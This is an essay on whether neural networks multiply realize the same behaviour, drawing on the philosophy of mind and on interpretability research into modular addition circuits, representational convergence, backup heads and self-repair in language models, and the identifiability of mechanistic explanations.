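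### Which differences count?

Shapiro proposed a stricter test in 2000, using corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design aren't two realizations of a corkscrew, because rigidity is the only property of the metal that helps to remove the cork, and both metals are rigid enough. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of toothed wings are better candidates, since they pull the cork out differently.

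Shapiro thought that even the better candidates for multiple realization face a dilemma. If two devices share the properties that let them do their job, there is only one realization. If they don't, little is true of both except that they do the job, and any law covering them will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. Networks A and B illustrate the second case fairly well, because it is hard to find anything interesting they share apart from computing XOR.

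Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, turned this test into four criteria. Two things are multiple realizers of a kind if:

1. one science or model puts them in the same category;
2. another puts them in different categories;
3. the features that separate them in the second are among those that qualify them for the first; and
4. the difference is more than the ordinary variation among members of one category.

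Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third criterion, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Two with handles of slightly different lengths pass the third but fail the fourth. Camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects pass all four, so Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realization occurs, but they think it is much rarer than philosophers have assumed.

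Bird hearing is one of the proposed cases of multiple realization that Polger and Shapiro (2017) reject in *Bird Brains*. Mammals process sound in the layered neocortex, while birds have no neocortex and use ball-like clusters of cells. But they cite evidence that the cells are very similar and their connections nearly identical. They conclude, provisionally, that birds and mammals hear by the same neural mechanism laid out differently in space. The equivalent in an artificial network would be the same hidden units listed in a different order.

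Network C doubles what goes into network A's hidden units and halves the output weights. It is like the corkscrew with a slightly longer handle, because its weights matter to computing XOR, but its difference from A is variation within one kind. Ken Aizawa, however, has argued that multiple realization often happens through compensatory differences, where a change in one part cancels a change in another and leaves the overall property exactly the same. C differs from A in this way, so it would count as multiple realization by his standard. That standard seems too generous for comparing networks, since anyone can produce endless copies like C without learning anything new about how to compute XOR.

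Other philosophers think Shapiro underestimates the real diversity of mechanisms. Weiskopf (2020) argues that the early stages of vision in different species involve distinct mechanisms even by the critics' own criteria. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, argues that we should expect diversity in general because natural selection favours structures for their effects. If two structures have the same effect, selection favours them equally, and over time it will keep both. Biologists once thought that all genes were made of DNA. Then they found viruses whose genes are RNA, and later prions, proteins that pass on their shape without any nucleic acid.

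Training a neural network resembles natural selection in this respect, because the training error depends only on the network's outputs. But the network's internal structure still affects training. Many training methods include weight decay, which penalises large weights, and gradient descent changes the weights in small steps from their starting values. Neither Rosenberg's argument nor Shapiro's is enough to determine how many mechanisms training will produce, so researchers have to examine the mechanisms inside trained networks.

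### Adding on a circle

Researchers have studied modular addition most closely. In this task, addition starts again at zero after reaching a fixed total, so on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. The network soon memorized these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

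Nanda and colleagues then worked out what it had learned. For each number a, the network stores the position of a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. To add two numbers, it adds their angles by means of the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

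Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, of cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At any frequency, some wrong answer sits next to the right one on the circle and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores, which widens the margin because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

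Several kinds of evidence support this account. At frequency 14, for example, the network's internal signal for cos(w(a + b)) was 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which is close to the identity's requirement that the two coefficients be equal. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Ablating all the others instead slightly improved its performance.

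### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design leads it to learn a different method. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the component that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the result. In the other, they fixed attention so that both numbers always contributed equally. Both kinds learned to add perfectly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

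The network with ordinary attention added the angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' account. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention makes possible. The network with fixed attention can't easily multiply, so it takes the average of the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at

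cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets gives the midpoint's direction from the centre, which depends only on the sum, and the factor in front gives its distance, which depends only on the difference. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices.

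A line has two ends, however. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 both make 6, but the first pair has its midpoint above the centre and the second below it (with angles measured anticlockwise from the right). The network deals with this by taking absolute values, which treat opposite points alike and are easy to build from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It then relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t to turn half the sum's angle into the whole angle. The two algorithms end up with these scores for an answer c:

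clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, a + b − c is zero, so the last cosine equals 1 in both formulas. The clock's score for the correct answer is therefore always 1, while the pizza's is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock with one circle, four ways of making 6 give:

| Sum | Distance apart on the clock | Clock score for 6 | Pizza score for 6 |
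|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero and can't tell 0 + 6 from 1 + 7. Pizza networks solve this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

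Three tests supported the difference between the networks. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained only about 75%. The second test measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each input's position. The responses must match if only the average matters, and their similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. The third test measured distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the score for the correct answer depends mostly on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

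Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually from fixed to ordinary. Networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to use both methods, with one circle working as a clock and another as a pizza.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of one-layer transformers that had learned to add perfectly stored numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. This is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. Part of the conflict may come from how Zhong and colleagues measured circularity. They counted a network as circular only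 if its four main directions of variation were almost perfect waves, so a network that mixed several circles could have failed the test.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 16 is the only number from 0 to 65 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 11. One can therefore add modulo 66 by working out the sum's remainders for 6 and 11 separately, then finding the one number in that range that has both.

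If a unit's activation follows cos(2π·11a/66), it depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6, because the expression simplifies to cos(2πa/6). Numbers with the same remainder therefore form a group that produces the same activation. There are no such exact groups if the modulus is 67, which is prime. But cos(2π·11a/67) still almost repeats every six steps, since adding 6 to a brings the angle back to within about 5 degrees of where it started. McCracken and colleagues call sets of numbers that produce nearly the same activation approximate cosets. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the correct answer is the only number that is in every set selected this way.

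They tested this on both of Zhong and colleagues' types of transformer and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and many moduli. In every design, each first-layer unit added together one wave for each input. Replacing the units with the fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100%. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When exact groups existed, as with modulus 66, networks tended to use them.

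So the clock and the pizza follow the same template. Both choose some frequencies, use each to narrow down the answer, and combine the results. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard procedure for searching a network of connected points, which programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits compute the intermediate quantities very differently. The template also doesn't determine how many frequencies a network uses. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned positions for the numbers use every available frequency, 29 of them for a modulus of 59, whereas the transformers in earlier studies used between three and seven. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this change but don't know why it happens.

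*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further, arguing that the pizza's disc is a flattened torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and that networks of every design it examined convert these two shapes into scores in the same way. A pair of numbers, each with its own position on a circle, corresponds to a point on a torus. Four coordinates describe that point, a cosine and a sine for each number. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together leaves two coordinates, which flattens the torus into a disc.

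This is good evidence that the networks have much in common, but the differences Zhong and colleagues measured remain. The template is a reasonable explanation of why either type of network gets modular sums right. Explaining why one network is less confident when the two numbers are far apart also requires knowing that it averages. The clock and the pizza clearly meet Polger and Shapiro's first and third criteria, since both add, and the clock does so by multiplying while the pizza does so by averaging. Whether they meet the second and fourth is disputed, and the hybrid networks make it harder to say that the difference is one of kind.

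Researchers can also mistake a difference in their tools for a difference between networks. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a messier method than those trained to add, one that involved every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so to multiply 2 by 6 one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the multiplying network uses only a few frequencies, much like the network that adds.

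The method also appears in a diffusion model, a quite different design that generates images by gradually removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The model also converted the numbers into waves and combined the waves using trigonometric identities. By Shapiro's standard, this is stronger evidence of convergence than finding the same method in another transformer.

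### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining two items that meets a few basic conditions. Another example is combining permutations, or ways of rearranging things. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda used such tasks to ask whether networks trained in the same way learn the same thing. They proposed a generalization of the clock. Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network looks up the matrices for its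 two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

A group usually has several essentially different sets of matrices that would work. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks all used the same family of methods, but which sets a network learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. They took this as mixed evidence for universality. A researcher who had studied one network would know which family of methods to look for in the next, but not which sets of matrices it used.

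Dashiell Stander and colleagues disagreed in 2024. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. One example of a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move card 1 to position 4. If the first rearrangement moves card 1 to position 3 and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 4, the combined rearrangement must be in that set, which leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers. Similar facts about the other cards leave only one.

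The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a unit that tracks cosets will also show the patterns that someone looking for matrices expects to find. For example, whether a rearrangement moves card 1 to position 4 is one entry in a matrix that represents the rearrangement. In a later 2024 paper, Wilson Wu and colleagues described structure that both accounts had missed, and tested their description by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took a third of the time needed to check every case. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

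Some of the apparent variety in these studies therefore comes from differences in the explanations rather than in the networks. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets, but acknowledge that they haven't examined the many groups between modular addition and permutations.

### Which neurons recur in language models?

Interpretability researchers call the idea that similar features and circuits appear in different networks the universality hypothesis. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that findings about small networks may also hold for the largest ones if the hypothesis is true, but that researchers may have to start again with each new model if it is false.

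Wes Gurnee and colleagues tested whether separately trained language models develop the same neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They ran five versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that differed only in their random starting points on 100 million tokens of text. They then measured how closely the activation of each neuron in one model tracked that of every neuron in the others. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in all the other models. These neurons were unusually easy to interpret. For instance, some responded to a particular letter or word, and some made the model more or less certain about the next token.

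The other 95% or more of the neurons may still represent the same information in different models, because a network can store information in a combination of neurons, and two networks can use different combinations. Matching neurons one by one would miss this, much as comparing the layers of a mammal's cortex with the clusters in a bird's brain would miss the similarity of their connections. The result does show that individual neurons are usually too fine a unit for comparing language models, even models that share a design and training data.

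### Do representations converge?

A coarser approach ignores single neurons and compares which inputs produce similar activations in each network. Minyoung Huh and colleagues did this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), mainly by comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the few other inputs with the closest activations in one network, do the same for a second network, and calculate the proportion that appear in both lists. The score is the average proportion over all inputs, and it is 1 if the lists always match.

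In XOR network A, the nearest neighbour of (0, 1) is (1, 0), because the two have identical hidden states. In network B, the nearest neighbours of (0, 1) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A and B also share no nearest neighbours for the other three inputs, so they score 0. A and C score 1 if ties are broken the same way, because doubling every activation doesn't change which hidden states are closest.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They also compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures and the language models the captions. Better language models were more similar to image models, though nobody had trained them on images. They propose that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, which is the common source of pictures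 and text.

But the highest score between language and image models was only about 0.16. With roughly 1,000 pictures and 10 neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance but far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues reported in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that they could translate one text model's representations into another's without examples of matching pairs. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real representations, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. That would be very hard unless the models arranged texts in a similar way. But the result covers only text models, so it supports a narrower claim than Huh and colleagues' claim about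 text and images.

Two papers from 2026 are more critical. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues show that some similarity scores rise just because networks get bigger. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to measure the score a pair of networks would get by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs then disappeared, though networks still tended to place the same inputs near each other. *Back into Plato's Cave*, by Sophia Koepke and colleagues, questions even this remaining similarity. They found that agreement between image and language models fell substantially when they used millions of examples instead of about a thousand. The nearest neighbour of a photograph of a beagle may be the only other dog in a small collection, but in a huge one two networks match only if both place the same dog, out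 of thousands, closest to it. The remaining agreement seems to be mostly about broad categories, so Bechtel and Mundale's warning about grain also applies here.

If every input had the same neighbours in two networks, this would show that the networks arrange inputs alike at one stage. They could still have different mechanisms, because they could arrive at this arrangement differently or use it differently afterwards. Researchers would need interventions, such as interchange interventions, to establish how each network produces and uses the arrangement.

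### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, which they call the contravariance principle. If a brain and an artificial network can both do something as hard as recognising objects in ordinary photographs, their mechanisms are more likely to be alike than if both can do something easy. Cao and Yamins advise researchers modelling the brain to train networks on demanding tasks rather than simplified ones.

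Adding a requirement to a task can rule out solutions but can't create new ones. For example, networks A and B both compute XOR on four inputs, but only B would pass if the task also required an output of 0 at x = y = 0.5. Huh and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why image models that can do more tasks are more alike.

However, the principle holds only while the range of available networks stays the same. Harder tasks usually need larger networks, which can use mechanisms that smaller ones can't. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, adding layers while keeping the task the same made circular solutions less common. Difficulty therefore has to be judged relative to what the network can do. Modular addition is very easy for a four-layer transformer, so the variety found there may exaggerate how much variety to expect in a language model that barely has the capacity for everything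 it is trained to do.

How a network is trained also affects its mechanism. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), compared two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. The first network had separate, reusable parts, and changing one weight could open and close the skull's mouth. The second had no such organization, and changing its weights mostly distorted the picture. Drawing one picture is an easy task, so Cao and Yamins can accept this result. But it means that knowing a network does a task perfectly may not be enough to predict its mechanism.

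The principle also requires a way to count solutions. Rescaling can turn any ReLU network into infinitely many others with exactly the same outputs, as it turned A into C, however hard the task is. Cao and Yamins's claim can be true only if these rescaled versions count as one solution. To test the claim, researchers have to say in advance which differences between networks they will ignore.

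## Can a single network produce the same behaviour in more than one way?

Researchers can look for multiple realization across systems by comparing humans with octopuses, or one trained network with another. Some philosophers think it can also occur within one system. This would weaken Lewis and Kim's reply to Putnam, which was to reduce pain separately in each type of nervous system. If a single brain can realize pain in several ways, then pain can't be identified with a single neural state even in that brain.

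The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this stronger claim to Block, who argued in 1978 that psychologists would lose most of their generalizations if they narrowed their categories enough to match each one to a neural state. In 1993 Endicott added evidence that brains reorganize during development, after injury and when tasks change. Terence Horgan suggested in the same year that a belief or desire might well have several neural realizers even in one person whose brain structure stayed fixed, though he stressed that nobody knew whether this was so. A trained language model is a good place to look for something similar, because its weights don't change while it runs.

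### Many settings, one rhythm

A small group of neurons in the lobster drives part of its stomach by firing in a repeating three-part pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled this circuit with three neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, which gave 20,250,000 combinations. They compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts.

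About 2.2% of the circuits (452,516) fell within the lobsters' normal range on every feature. These circuits included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven connections ranged in strength from zero to the highest value tested. The seventh connection was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for another set of model circuits with closely matching rhythms, in which seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

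All of Prinz and colleagues' circuits have the same wiring diagram, so a critic like Shapiro could call them one mechanism with different settings. Aizawa, who accepts compensatory differences as multiple realization, would probably disagree. The simulations show how circuits could differ between lobsters. Prinz and colleagues predict but do not show that compensation happens within a single animal, although they cite experiments in which neurons offset a change in one type of ion channel by adjusting others. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to find out how real circuits are built.

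Circuits that produce the same rhythm may still respond differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that injecting current can reveal differences between circuits that otherwise seem identical. Interpretability researchers use ablation for the same purpose, but it has produced some unexpected results in language models.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

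In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". On average, the right name's logit (its score as the next word) exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56. The team traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, in which three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output.

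Ablating all three name movers at once shrank the gap by only 5%, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, made up for most of the loss. Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a network compensates for a removed component by distinguishing two measures of the component's importance. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into logits. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's logit, with every other component's output held fixed. The total effect of removing the component is the change in the logit when the outputs of later components can change in response.

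*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, removing the head should lower that logit by 0.5 when nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues expected removing a layer to have a total effect at least as large as its direct effect, since removal might also disrupt later layers. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the direct effects of the later layers again. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. At the middle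 layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the top answer's logit.

Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer often added more to the answer's logit than before, as layer 20 did after the ablation of layer 18. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late feedforward layers (the layers of ordinary units between attention layers) normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

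Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

### Two redundant networks

Two tiny networks show how redundancy can hide a component's importance. Each has two hidden units, p and q, and should output 1 when its input x is 1, and 0 when x is 0.

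Network D: p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x), output = min(1, p + q)

Network E: p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − p), output = p + q

In D, both units respond to the input, and one of them is enough to produce the output. In E, q responds only to whatever p has left out. When x = 1, ablating the units has these results:

| Units removed | D: p | D: q | D: output | E: p | E: q | E: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
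| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, removing either unit alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, but removing both destroys it. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In E, p has a direct effect of 1, but removing it has a total effect of 0. D and E produce the same outputs under every combination of removals, but their activations distinguish them, because q is active in the intact D and inactive in the intact E.

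Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran a version of this experiment on GPT-2 and found a similar pattern. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap between the names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups resemble q in E, except that they already contribute something in the intact model.

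Single removals can also exaggerate importance. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time produced increases in prediction error that add up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token. Removing all three together increased the error by only 8.07. This may be because the layers depend on one another, so that removing one already loses much of the benefit of the others, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

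### What causes self-repair?

Self-repair extends beyond facts and names to ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads one at a time from models of several families and sizes, and found that downstream components compensated for many of the heads in later layers. The compensation was partial and erratic: for the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and so excessive on another that removing the head improved the prediction.

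Some of this compensation is a side effect of rescaling. Before computing its logits, a transformer rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a helpful head tends to shrink the total, so the rescaling magnifies the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as rough. They also found neurons that partly erase what earlier heads add. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

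This partial cancellation happens even when nobody interferes with the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern appears gradually during training, and the correction is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is larger. But it can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads and doesn't show this pattern.

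Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more unified explanation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting the signal from these neurons, they moved it step by step from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They call the strength of the signal λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 after a full reversal. A later unit's contribution to the right verdict, E, followed an approximately straight line:

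E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at the halfway point, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units follow the same rule before and after damage, rather than switching on in response to it.

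Network E works this way. When x = 1, q equals 1 − p for any value of p between 0 and 1, so if p falls to 0.5, q rises to 0.5. No part of E detects that p is missing. This explanation is simpler than assuming a special repair process, but Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on one task and read the verdict from a single token. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate might suggest, so the mix of causes probably depends on the task and the components.

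Some evidence suggests that self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in a vision model, and finds that it depends on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, although in one of them, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically didn't recover from interventions on early layers.

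### Is self-repair multiple realization?

Self-repair is multiple realization only if something else does the missing component's job. Rescaling and weaker erasure don't qualify, because they keep the answer's logit high without copying a name or recalling a fact. Backup heads are better candidates. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when GPT-2's name movers were removed, backup heads attended more to the right name and raised its logit. Erasure also weakened, because "negative" heads, which normally lower that logit, attended less to the name.

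By Polger and Shapiro's standard, the four backup heads that closely resemble name movers are more like spare corkscrews of the same design than a new way to remove a cork. Even so, their existence means that name moving in GPT-2 isn't identical to the activity of three particular heads. Rushing and Nanda also observed backup heads moving names on ordinary text without any ablation, so GPT-2 does the same job with different heads in different contexts while its weights stay fixed. This is close to the possibility Horgan raised about brains, though on a much smaller scale and with realizers that may not differ much. More generally, a network's internal activity can vary widely while its behaviour stays the same.

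### Removing a part and seeing what happens

Researchers often look for circuits by removing components and keeping those whose removal affects the model's behaviour. Self-repair makes a negative result ambiguous, since a component whose removal has little effect may be irrelevant, or it may be important but have a backup. Rushing and Nanda think this is usually a limited problem in practice. Circuit research mostly needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and because repair is usually partial, removing an important component still tends to have a noticeable effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

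A mechanist can reply that redundancy is part of the mechanism, so a good explanation should describe it. Wang and colleagues built this idea into a test they call completeness. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its components affects the circuit and the whole network in the same way. Unit p alone is not a complete circuit for D or E, because removing p leaves nothing in the circuit, but the network still outputs 1. The test is demanding, since even 26 components have about 67 million possible subsets. Wang and colleagues' own circuit failed it. When they removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the model, the resulting gaps between the names differed by as much as 87% of the original gap.

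Gong and colleagues made the search more manageable by measuring the effect of removing each head, both with the name movers present and without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. In network E, removing q has no effect while p is present, but has an effect of 1 once p is gone. Removing a unit that always outputs 0 has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely silent backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact network, even if we know each one's activation, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone.

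Their method ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups roughly halved its incompleteness. In eight other models, the heads it selected improved circuits more than randomly chosen heads did. Researchers must still choose which components to remove first, so the method can miss backups for components they don't remove.

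These results support the mechanist's reply, because researchers can describe redundancy in terms of parts and how they interact. But which parts they need to include depends on the question. The name movers largely explain why GPT-2 chose "Mary" rather than "John" on a particular run, just as one fox's encounter with a rabbit explains why that fox caught it. To explain why GPT-2 still chooses "Mary" without the name movers, researchers also have to include the backups. A circuit that leaves them out wrongly implies that the behaviour would disappear without the name movers.

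## Can several mechanistic explanations fit the same network equally well?

In multiple realization, different mechanisms do the same job. Interpretability researchers can also face the reverse, where several incompatible descriptions of the mechanism fit a single network with fixed weights. Something like this happened with the networks that combine permutations, where one group of researchers found matrix multiplication and another found cosets. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets the field's own criteria.

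Two descriptions can differ without conflicting. XOR network A counts the ones in its input and also detects whether its inputs differ, but the second description is a coarser version of the first. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

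### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They searched in two ways for explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR.

The first strategy, "where-then-what", finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what that part does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in isolation from the rest of the network and kept those that made no errors. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and tried to label every unit as a logic gate. An interpretation was consistent if applying each unit's gate to the 0 or 1 values of the units that feed it gave the same result as running the network and translating the unit's activation into 0 or 1. They found 85 perfect circuits with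 an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

In Network B, one circuit has two interpretations. Its unit h1 is active only when x alone is 1, and h2 only when y alone is 1. The output unit could be combining them with OR or with XOR, because these gates differ only when both inputs are 1, and h1 and h2 are never active together. Intervening to set both hidden units to 1 can help decide between them. The output is then 2, which is closer to the 1 expected from OR than to the 0 expected from XOR.

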